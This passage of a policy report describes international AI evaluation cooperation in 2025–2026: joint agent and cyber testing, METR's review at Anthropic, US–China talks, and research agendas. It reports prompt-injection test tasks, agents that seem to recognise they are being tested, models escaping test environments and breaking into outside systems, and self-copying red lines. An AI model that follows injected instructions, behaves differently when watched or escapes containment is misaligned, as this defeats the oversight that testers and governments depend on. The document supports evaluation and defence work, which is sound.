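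The British institute also tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking exercises, and on an internal French cybersecurity benchmark with 13,000 prompts. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. Each task ran ten times, because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Having learned from the first exercise, the members agreed on prompts and software in advance, which made the review faster, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The same document cautions against using the results to judge whether any model is fit for release.

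### July 2025: agents that leak and defraud

The third exercise, the Network's largest up to then, tested AI agents, systems that plan and then act through software tools such as email or a web browser. Unlike a chatbot, an agent may cause harm without anyone acting on its answers. Nine of the ten members took part, and the United States is not listed among them. The Network published the results on 17 July 2025, when it met in Vancouver.

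Singapore led the strand on leaks of sensitive information and on fraud. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. That makes about 1,400 versions, although the summary in the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* gives about 1,500. Most tasks came from public benchmarks. Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud, which begin to cover the local scams that foreign testers tend to overlook. The agents used simulated tools, so they could not send real money or data.

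The tasks put an agent in one of three situations.

| Situation | Safe behaviour |
|---|---|
| The user asks for something harmful | Refuse |
| The user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page that the agent opens contains a malicious instruction | Do the task and ignore the instruction |
| The user's harmless request is vague, or would expose private information if carried out carelessly | Ask for clarification, or do the task without the harmful part |

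Model A, a large closed model, and Model B, a smaller open-weight one, acted as agents. Human annotators read the whole record of what each agent had done, including its reasoning and its use of tools, and marked it as a pass or a fail:

pass rate = tasks that people marked as a pass / all tasks

Model A passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, with a mean of 46%. Model B passed 14% to 35%, with a mean of 23%. In the February exercise, which used ordinary conversation, some groups of tasks had pass rates of about 99%. The models and topics differed, but Seah and colleagues thought the gap was large enough to suggest that safety is harder to achieve in agents.

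The low pass rates include failures that were not dangerous. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, on the vague requests, if it could not operate the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The exercise therefore partly measured incompetence, and a more capable agent that could finish the tasks might do better or worse on safety.

The comparison between languages is also weak. Each figure comes from a single run, and for a pass rate of 46% on 156 tasks the usual 95% margin of error is

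1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 156) ≈ 0.08,

or eight percentage points in either direction. English came out slightly ahead overall, at about 40%, but only because of Model A. Translation errors added noise. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, for example, the tool could fail for reasons that had nothing to do with the agent.

The exercise also tested whether AI models can replace human graders, which would make testing much cheaper. Two further models, C and D, judged the same records. Model C disagreed with the human verdict in about 23% of cases on average and Model D in about 28%, and disagreement was generally greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The model judges were usually too lenient. In one task an agent was told to move money out of stolen accounts, and both judges classed the request as harmless. In Mandarin, however, they were stricter than the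 human graders. Because the direction of the bias changes with the language, it can't be corrected in the way a consistent bias could, and a human check is needed in each language.

The human annotators also disagreed among themselves, for instance over whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. In at least seven of the English runs, the agents seemed to realise that they were in a simulation. One produced false personal data as asked and added advice about using such simulations responsibly. Its makers could reasonably argue that it would have refused in real life, and the test provides no way to check this.

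### July 2025: which settings change a cyber test

The British institute led the cybersecurity strand. It ran the tests with the EU's AI Office and Australia, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). They tested two open-weight models, E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 tasks. The institutes were more interested in which of a tester's choices would change the score than in how well the models could hack. They gave each model ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), then changed one setting at a time.

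Most settings mattered less than the testers had expected. Changing the instructions or removing a single tool made no significant difference, and doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect, so a government that reads "the model solved most of the hacking tasks" learns little unless it knows which tasks were used.

Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Seah and colleagues report that Model E got worse at high temperatures while Model F was stable, but the British summary gives the opposite result. The labels were probably swapped in the summary, since the detailed report gives the result twice and offers an explanation for it. The error is harmless here, but an official who had only the summary could not have noticed it.

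Repeating the tasks was worthwhile, because Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same on 39. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off. In the fraud and leakage strand, each agent had only one attempt at each task, which casts some doubt on that strand's results. Faults in the test environment also turned up in 13 to 40% of the tasks that the models failed, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

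### What the members exchanged

The table shows who took part and which models they tested.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Singapore, United Kingdom |
| Also took part | Other members commented | Australia, Canada, European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea; the United States helped with analysis | Australia, Canada, European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea |
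| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Six anonymous models in the main tests |
| Main subject | Whether teams get the same score | Safeguards in ten languages | Agents in nine languages; cyber tests |

The United States' role shrank with each exercise. It helped to lead the first and contributed to the analysis of the second. In the third, its only visible contribution was software, the version of Cybench that the other institutes ran.

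The institutes mostly shared tasks, simulated tools, translations, scoring guides, code, logs and transcripts, which is more than scientists usually get from a published paper. Officials in Kenya and Canada could read, line by line, what an agent had done in a test that someone else had run. The institutes also depended on one another, since Singapore ran the tests and others judged the answers in Kiswahili or Korean.

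The members withheld the names of the models in the third exercise, so a regulator cannot use the results to act on a product. The published exercises also exclude results from the tests that institutes run at home on unreleased models. Those tests matter most for public safety, and institutes seem to share them in smaller groups. Hersey (2024) reported in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* that the American and British institutes jointly tested a model from Anthropic in 2024. Hersey wondered whether Britain's apparent reluctance to make developers hand over their models, and doubts about the American institute's future, would harm cooperation.

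### A new name and American aims

The American government kept its institute but changed the institute's purpose and took "safety" out of its name. It is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In December 2025 CAISI hosted the other members of the Network in San Diego, and the Network also dropped "safety" from its name.

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* presents the change as a new focus on the science of evaluation. The members have also changed their aims. In 2024 they wanted to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and to suggest ways of reducing them. They now want recognised methods of measurement that support "confident adoption". A body that only measures can report that a model has become better at hacking without having to say whether that is a cause for concern. In San Diego, members and companies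 could not agree on whether an evaluation needs a risk model, which describes the causal path from a capability to a harm.

NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI takes part in the Network to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will continue to advocate for American interests. Other governments presumably pursue their own interests too, though they seldom say so as bluntly. The statement makes Chinese membership hard to imagine and gives governments outside the Network a reason to wonder whether its methods are neutral.

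The narrower focus has probably also kept the United States in the Network. The American government left its name off the 2026 Safety Report and voted against the UN panel, but it has considerable influence in the Network. NIST said that the members' preliminary consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work. Britain coordinates the Network in 2026, so the United States does not run it alone.

### The best practice document

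The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first joint guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It is written for third-party evaluators, meaning testers who work for neither the developer nor the user of a model, and builds on a NIST draft. Much of it reads like a list of lessons from the three exercises:

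- Testers should score every model's answers by the same rules. They may vary the prompts if they want to find out the best a model can do.
- They should keep the questions they use to refine a test apart from those they report on. As a starting point, 70 to 80% of the questions go to refinement and 20 to 30% to the final result.
- They should keep full logs of the tested model and of any model that acts as judge, with the exact versions and settings. An average score is not enough.
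- They should check a sample of the automated grades against human ones.
- They should keep some questions or answers private, so that developers cannot train on them.
- If a model remarks that it is being tested, they should report it. A model that makes no such remark may still have noticed, and nobody yet has a good way to measure that.

A tester who followed these rules would have avoided most of the trouble of November 2024. But the guidance covers only automated tests of what a model can do, using existing benchmarks. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, and the interpretation of results. These areas bear most directly on risk. The members started with the part they could agree on, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*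 (2026) announced that agents would get particular attention next.

### What evaluators should share

In San Diego, the members had not settled what testers should publish and what they should withhold. The Canadian institute proposed an answer in July 2026 in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department, ISED. The paper starts from a presumption of openness and recommends that evaluators state the purpose of a test, its method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in the result and any conflict of interest.

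The Canadian institute would then withhold three kinds of material from the public. The first is test questions that are dangerous in themselves, because a test of knowledge about weapons has to contain some of that knowledge. The second is detailed accounts of how testers got past a model's safeguards, which others could follow. The third is other test questions, because published questions tend to end up in the training data of later models. Evaluators can still describe how they built and checked the set of dangerous questions.

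The public gets enough information to understand the result. Trusted bodies, such as governments and the Network's members, can receive more under suitable controls. The developer may need everything, including the weaknesses, to fix them. This scheme is sensible, but it is one member's advice. The evaluator decides who counts as trusted, and a developer that supplied the model in confidence may also have a say.

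Three obstacles keep this scheme from becoming a full exchange of results. The first is that institutes depend on developers for access to closed models. Most of the Network's members have no legal power to demand a model, the European Commission being the main exception, so they test on terms that the developer accepts. An institute that passed confidential findings to nine foreign governments without permission might not be given access again.

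State secrecy can also limit what members share. The Network's public guidance is marked "OFFICIAL", the lowest of Britain's three classification levels. A finding that a model gives real help with a biological weapon would probably be classified higher, and governments share such material only with partners they have security agreements with. Four of the ten members (Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States) belong to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, and would presumably share secret findings more easily with each other than with Kenya or Singapore.

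The third obstacle is commercial, because information about how a company trains its models is valuable to its rivals even when it poses no danger to the public. A case from November 2026 shows how much can be left out of a published assessment for this reason.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, California, is not a member of the Network. From mid-August to late October 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. The material included figures on training, computing power and the scores of unreleased models. No government institute has publicly described such deep access to a company's research process.

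*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter article by Mowshowitz (2026), reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimated that most of the gain probably came from AI itself.

Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the text, but METR kept the right to disclose that it had done so and to say whether the findings depended on the missing information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states in its opening paragraph that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions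 was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

The reason deserves to be taken seriously, because if faster AI research is dangerous, a report that helped other companies speed up would add to the danger. Anthropic had made the same general point a few weeks earlier in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), where it explained that it gives evaluators deep access because it cannot publish everything itself. But the redactions also protect a commercial advantage, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. An outsider cannot tell which motive explains a given redaction.

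A reader in another government sees the conclusion without most of the evidence for it. Mowshowitz inferred from the redactions that METR's full case was stronger than the one it could publish. That may be so, but METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different estimate. METR and Anthropic did disagree on a related question. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

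Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" safety claims is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Accountants know roughly what another accountant's audit of a company involved, but an evaluator of advanced AI is still making a judgement, and the field cannot develop standards if nobody else can examine the grounds for that judgement.

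METR's independence is better protected than that of most evaluators. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models. The weak point is that no second reviewer checks the evidence. Under the Canadian scheme, a few government institutes could study the full evidence under controls and say publicly whether they agreed with the assessment. Readers would still have to trust someone, but they would no longer have to rely on a single evaluator whose text the company could cut.

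### Could countries accept each other's tests?

Mutual recognition means that one government accepts a test done in another country, so the company does not have to repeat it. Since 1981, OECD countries have accepted each other's safety data on chemicals if the laboratory followed agreed test guidelines and is inspected under a common system.

AI testing has the beginnings of agreed guidelines but no comparable system of inspection. AI models are also less stable than chemicals. A chemical is the same substance everywhere, but the Network's own guidance warns that companies hosting the same model may serve it with materially different capabilities. The first exercise also shows the risk of relying on a score alone. The other participants found the error because they could see the logs, and nobody would have found it if they had simply accepted Singapore's 89.9%.

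Mutual recognition would also save little effort for now, because most members have no law requiring general-purpose AI to be tested before it is sold. The EU comes closest, with a code of practice that calls for developers' evaluations to be valid and reproducible. A foreign test that followed the Network's guidance could probably help to show that, but it is unclear whether the AI Office would accept one in place of its own.

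Recognition of another institute's results looks realistic for routine work. If Kenyan annotators have checked a model's answers in Kiswahili and shared the transcripts, the French institute gains little by repeating the check. The same goes for an automated test of ordinary capabilities, provided the logs come with the score and another institute can rerun a sample. For tests of agents, the members would first have to agree on what counts as a pass, which their own annotators could not always do in 2025. Recognition is further off still for tests of the most dangerous capabilities, because the institute asked to accept the result may not be allowed to see the questions, the transcripts or even the model's name.

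## Dialogues among scientists, think tanks and officials

China does not belong to the Network, so its testers do not take part when the ten members exchange logs and transcripts. Chinese and American experts learn how the other side sees AI risk mostly by meeting. These meetings produce far less data than joint tests, but the participants exchange judgements, definitions and plans, and sometimes write a text together. Researchers and officials from friendly countries hold similar meetings with fewer obstacles.

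### The Forum for Cooperation on AI

Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies run the Forum for Cooperation on AI. It brings together senior officials from Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, and experts from companies, universities and civil society. The Forum had held 29 dialogues by the end of March 2026, on subjects including the EU's rules for checking high-risk systems, national AI strategies in Africa, the electricity and water that data centres use, and the uneven spread of AI across firms and countries.

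The meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. An official can therefore try out an idea that a minister has not approved.

The dialogue of 23 July 2026 shows how the work proceeds.

1. Tanner and colleagues sent participants a briefing paper on that summer's summits. It described the G7 meeting in France, the Global Dialogue in Geneva, China's World AI Conference in Shanghai and several American initiatives, and it ended with five questions.
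2. The participants discussed these subjects in two panels.
3. On 11 August, Brookings published the briefing paper together with a summary of the discussion that named no speakers.

One of the five questions was how Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and rare earths, differs from China's Belt and Road Initiative. In the discussion, which included officials from seven governments, several participants asked what Pax Silica could offer without a public plan. Speakers also criticized the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China has proposed and 29 countries have signed up to, as more of an exercise in appearances than a source of clear commitments. Several worried that the two projects together would push governments into an American camp and a Chinese one.

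Participants also said, as the briefing paper did not, that the Safety Report's three categories of risk (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects) now appear in Chinese AI law and guide work there on tracking risks. If so, an assessment that Britain commissioned has shaped monitoring in China. But the summary does not identify the speaker or the law, so a reader cannot easily check the claim. The rule against naming speakers lets officials talk freely, but it also makes their statements weak evidence.

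The Forum's influence is just as hard to establish. It discussed AI institutes in May 2024 and again that November, shortly before the Network's first meeting, and all seven of its governments became founding members of the Network. The discussions may have helped, or the organisers may have chosen a subject governments were already working on. The Forum does have the contacts that Haas thought experts need. Cameron Kerry was once acting US Secretary of Commerce, and Elham Tabassi led work on AI risk at NIST before she moved to Brookings.

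Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft give Brookings unrestricted donations, and Brookings states that these do not influence its findings. The choice of participants is a bigger limitation, because the seven governments are on good terms and discuss China without any Chinese officials present.

### Brookings and Tsinghua

Brookings also runs a Track II dialogue on AI and security with the Center for International Security and Strategy at China's Tsinghua University. The dialogue began in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. The participants include former officials, but none represents a government.

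Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, says such dialogues cover loss of control, cyberattacks, biological risks, terminology and confidence-building measures (steps such as advance notice that make each side's behaviour less alarming to the other). She fears that governments will increasingly mistake a technical failure for an attack. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and entered a Chinese power company's network, the Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from the United States and have no quick way to find out that nobody had ordered it.

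The dialogue has also produced three reports on AI terms. Shared definitions matter because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An American who proposes talks on AI safety may have faulty software in mind, while a Chinese official may hear a proposal about national security. Agreed definitions let both sides find out whether they disagree, though they do not resolve any disagreement.

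David Edelman and Ryan Hass, two former American officials who take part, described the dialogue in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Edelman said it rests on mutual interest, since the two governments do not trust each other. Participants pass ideas to officials, who rarely have time for long discussions or 50-page studies of their own. The governments can then adopt an idea, ignore it or deny any connection with it. Hass said progress had been "very jagged", with some rounds seeming to achieve nothing and others achieving a great deal.

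Because the dialogue is deniable, governments can tolerate it more easily, but outsiders can hardly trace its effects. The most obvious candidate is the November 2024 statement in which Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. By then, the Track II participants had discussed AI and security for five years. But Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the Tsinghua centre, describes the statement without crediting the dialogue, and Edelman and Hass did not credit it in their conversation either. The United States had also adopted the principle on its own in 2022. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that the two governments negotiated only when and where to announce it, because each already favoured the policy for its own reasons. The dialogue may have made Chinese officials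 more comfortable with a joint statement, but there is no public evidence that it did.

Sun wants Track II participants to develop the principle further. Experts could divide the path to a nuclear launch into steps and examine the risk that AI adds at each one. They could also discuss which other strategic weapons the principle should cover. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so he thinks experts should focus on where to draw red lines.

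### The official talks

The American and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Hass calls the meeting "shambolic" and blames poor preparation, which left the two sides with different expectations. MacCarthy and Schonander add that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into trade and politics. Sun describes the meeting as a "cautious but meaningful step". MacCarthy and Schonander say it was about military uses of AI, while Sun says it was about technical risks and global governance. The Biden administration did not hold a second round.

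The talks resumed under President Donald Trump.

- May 2026: Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue between their governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from hostile groups, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.
- 19–20 September: the two governments held their first AI talks under Trump, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States. Bessent called the round "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) gives the Chinese commerce ministry's confirmation.
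- 24 September: Trump and Xi met in Washington. The White House then announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).
- 19 November: the two presidents met again in Shenzhen. Xi called for cooperation on safety and for human control of AI, while Trump opposed global rules, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported.

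The talks agreed in May took place, and their main result is the incident channel. Both governments confirmed it and promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The channel addresses Xiao's worry about accidents that look like attacks, but the two governments have not explained which events it covers. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it equally unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

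Before the September talks between the US and China, the consultant Paul Triolo expected a first meeting to settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The two governments have since agreed, at Trump's wish, to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. They have not published a definition of a "super intelligence incident", which would matter much more in a crisis than the name.

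On 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the next round to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, he instead described an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it from the same interview. One requires humans to take part in "any military decisions" made by AI, while the other applies this rule to a "major military operation". A drone that picks its own target would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. The article does not mention test methods, so it is unclear whether that exchange has begun.

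The American government has also set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Scientists can make demands that diplomats avoid. In the International Dialogues on AI Safety, senior researchers from China and Western countries meet for a few days and sign a short public statement. The leading figures have been Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. The first four meetings were as follows.

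| Place | Date | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023 | Governments should register the most advanced models, and at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety. |
| Beijing | March 2024 | No AI system should cross certain red lines, such as copying itself without human approval or helping people build weapons of mass destruction. |
| Venice | September 2024 | Countries should prepare together for AI emergencies and fund independent research on how to verify safety claims. |
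| Shanghai | July 2025 | Developers should demonstrate that a system is safe before they deploy it, and governments should agree on red lines that outsiders can verify. |

The demands became harder to meet and to check. Anyone with access to a budget can check whether a third of it went to safety. But to enforce a red line against self-copying, inspectors would need a test that a model cannot recognise as a test, and nobody has a reliable one. This is why verification became more prominent in the last two statements.

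The signatories are prestigious but have no mandate. Their agreement shows that concern about loss of control exists in more than one country. It does not show how common the concern is among Chinese or American scientists, because the organisers invite people who are willing to discuss it.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has organised a larger and more technical effort. In April 2025 it hosted the first International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, where researchers agreed on a list of problems that deserve more work. The organisers had drafted the list beforehand and revised it in response to comments. A second exchange in May 2026 led to a new edition of the list that July. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call it "a scientific consensus on technical AI safety research priorities, not a policy document".

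The 2026 edition had a steering committee of 14, of whom five work at Chinese institutions. The three lead writers came from Harvard, Cambridge and Concordia AI. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, supplied most of the secretariat, with help from Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit.

The text lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. It also lists people from the British, Japanese and South Korean AI institutes and the EU's AI Office, but nobody under the American institute. The contributors did not sign the text as scientists sign an open letter, and they do not necessarily endorse every priority, so "consensus" here means that the text survived comments from competing companies and countries.

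The first edition covered three research areas. The second added societal resilience, because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone would fail. The table gives one problem from each area.

| Research area | Example of an open problem |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Designing tests that still work when a model knows it is being tested |
| Development | Removing dangerous knowledge from an open-weight model so that others can't easily train it back in |
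| Control | Checking the AI systems that companies use to supervise other AI systems |
| Societal resilience | Screening orders for synthetic DNA, and repairing vulnerable software faster |

Bengio and colleagues made open-weight models a priority because they were only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. Open-weight models are a natural subject for China and the United States to study together. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so neither side has to reveal secrets to test them.

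A companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent only the permissions it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it. For each principle, it compares the rules in several jurisdictions, including the United States, China, Singapore and the EU, and describes what companies do in practice. Engineers in China and the United States could work from the same list even if their governments never agreed on a regulation.

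The case for the exercise is that safety research is "often an area of mutual interest", at least where it does not touch sensitive intellectual property. A country loses little if its rival's models become less likely to help terrorists. But agreeing on research priorities is easier than agreeing on the money to pursue them, and the text does not bind any funder. The contributors also noted that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. More research will not help much if companies have too little reason to use the methods they already know.

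### The call for an international body

On 13 October 2026, a much larger group of about 400 researchers from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for an international body to enforce safety standards, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). They were specifically concerned about AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. In a series of incidents, models had escaped from poorly secured test environments and broken into outside systems.

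The signatories want developers to isolate such models from external networks at first, under independent oversight. They propose an international body to set common containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents, with the registry eventually made public. They want developers to adopt strict standards immediately, without waiting for governments to create the body.

The letter came a month after six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures. The researchers thought voluntary promises were inadequate. The accord had no formal means of enforcement, and a company that takes a burdensome precaution may fall behind one that doesn't. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had said a few days earlier that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Even if she is right about Europe, the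 Act cannot require a laboratory in California or Hangzhou to secure its test environment if its model is not on the European market.

Yann LeCun did not sign. He has argued that the incidents were mainly engineering failures and do not point to a threat to humanity's existence. This disagreement matters less for this proposal than for most, since better containment is also the standard remedy for an engineering failure. It has more bearing on who should be in charge, because companies, national regulators and courts can usually handle ordinary engineering failures, whereas a danger that could spread to every country makes a stronger case for an international body.

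Unlike the people behind the Singapore Consensus, the 400 have a common policy project in Haas's sense. They also face a more hostile audience. The US government has rejected anything that resembles global governance of AI, and the proposed registry would publish information that the US–China incident channel will presumably keep between the two governments.

### How Chinese institutions monitor risk

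Besides attending dialogues, Chinese researchers write risk frameworks and test models. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. It sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line that no model should cross. The laboratory then tested leading Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, deception and self-copying. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the testers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. These results are out of date because the models of late 2026 are far more capable, but the method can be repeated.

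Concordia AI went further towards continuous monitoring in November 2025, when it opened a public platform that tracks leading models from China, the United States and Europe in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The platform combines tests of a model's capabilities with tests of its safeguards, because a capable model that refuses harmful requests poses less risk than an equally capable one that complies. The tests use public benchmarks and access that any customer can get, so Concordia AI needs no agreement with a foreign government but cannot test unreleased models.

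The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, publishes a yearly report on AI safety with foreign contributors. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led the latest edition, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*. Ó hÉigeartaigh works at Cambridge, and the contributors include people from SaferAI, the British Standards Institution, Huawei and Baidu, but the writing group came entirely from Chinese institutions and the conference itself. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* lists crime and other misuse, false information, and failures in critical systems as the most pressing risks. It calls for "forward-looking assessment" of catastrophic risks because too little is known about what could trigger them. The Safety Report puts more weight on emerging dangers, but the two reports' lists of risks overlap a good deal.

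Qiao and colleagues also assessed how well 24 countries had prepared, using 22 indicators and public information through August 2026. Fewer than 30% of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Most did better at setting up institutions than at testing models or verifying what companies do. The report proposes coordinated evaluations with comparable results, shared verification, and joint exercises for cross-border incidents. These proposals resemble the Network's work.

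Evidence from abroad also reaches China, along with its flaws. In the previous edition, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) used the OECD monitor's data to show that AI incidents had grown from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. They treated this rise as a sign of growing danger, although much of it probably reflects growing news coverage. They also argued for a system centred on the UN and blamed export controls for reducing the room for cooperation, which is close to the Chinese government's position.

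Chinese institutions have also started inviting others into their own projects. Tanner and colleagues reported that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, launched an initiative in Geneva in July 2026 that asks organisations worldwide to pool benchmarks and test capacity. If it attracts members, two international groups could be developing test methods, one with the United States and one with China.

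### What rivals can share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) examines what safety research the United States and China could do together without endangering either. It considers whether a joint project would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the partner an opportunity to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. The paper describes two areas as promising, verification (ways to check that another party keeps an agreement) and shared protocols (such as common procedures for running a test).

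MacCarthy and Schonander reach a similar conclusion for official talks. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and exchange methods for testing models, attacking them to find weaknesses, and keeping them in secure environments. The talks should focus on narrow subjects, such as cyberattacks, weapons and dangerous errors in critical infrastructure. Neither side would have to give anything up. They call this approach "parallel", a term they borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, meaning that each country adopts a precaution because it finds the precaution useful, whatever the other does.

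Others want the United States and China to go further. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has called for agreements that would constrain AI development in both countries, with tighter limits on China. Triolo hopes for a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander think both plans need more trust than exists yet. The weakness of their own plan is that if each side does only what it would have done anyway, the talks can spread good ideas but cannot stop a race in which both sides cut corners.

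The table sorts the main kinds of material by how safely rivals could share them.

| Material | Can rivals share it? |
|---|---|
| Definitions and lists of risks | Yes. They contain no technology. |
| General methods for testing and reporting | Mostly. A better method may also help a developer find out how to improve a model. |
| Research on making open-weight models safer | Mostly. Both sides already have the models. |
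| Warnings about a serious incident | Yes, if they describe the danger without explaining how to repeat it. |
| Test questions about weapons, and working ways round safeguards | No. The material is dangerous in itself. |
| Unreleased models and training methods | No. These are the core of the competition. |

The cases in the middle rows are the most difficult. To warn China about a dangerous flaw in widely used software, an American official would have to identify the software. Chinese engineers could then repair their systems, but Chinese hackers could also attack unrepaired American ones. The official would probably wait until American companies had fixed the flaw, which would make the warning safer but less useful.

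The case of Claude Mythos shows how governments and companies limited access to advanced AI models in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that Mythos had found unknown vulnerabilities in software, and it gave selected organisations access so they could protect themselves. The group grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In June the American government restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. It later lifted the restriction on Fable 5 but kept the more capable Mythos 5 for approved American users. Until 11 October, Washington also barred American laboratories from giving Britain's AI institute early access to models, according to Reuters. These limits on a close ally suggest that Washington will not give China access to American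 models.

### Export controls and research security

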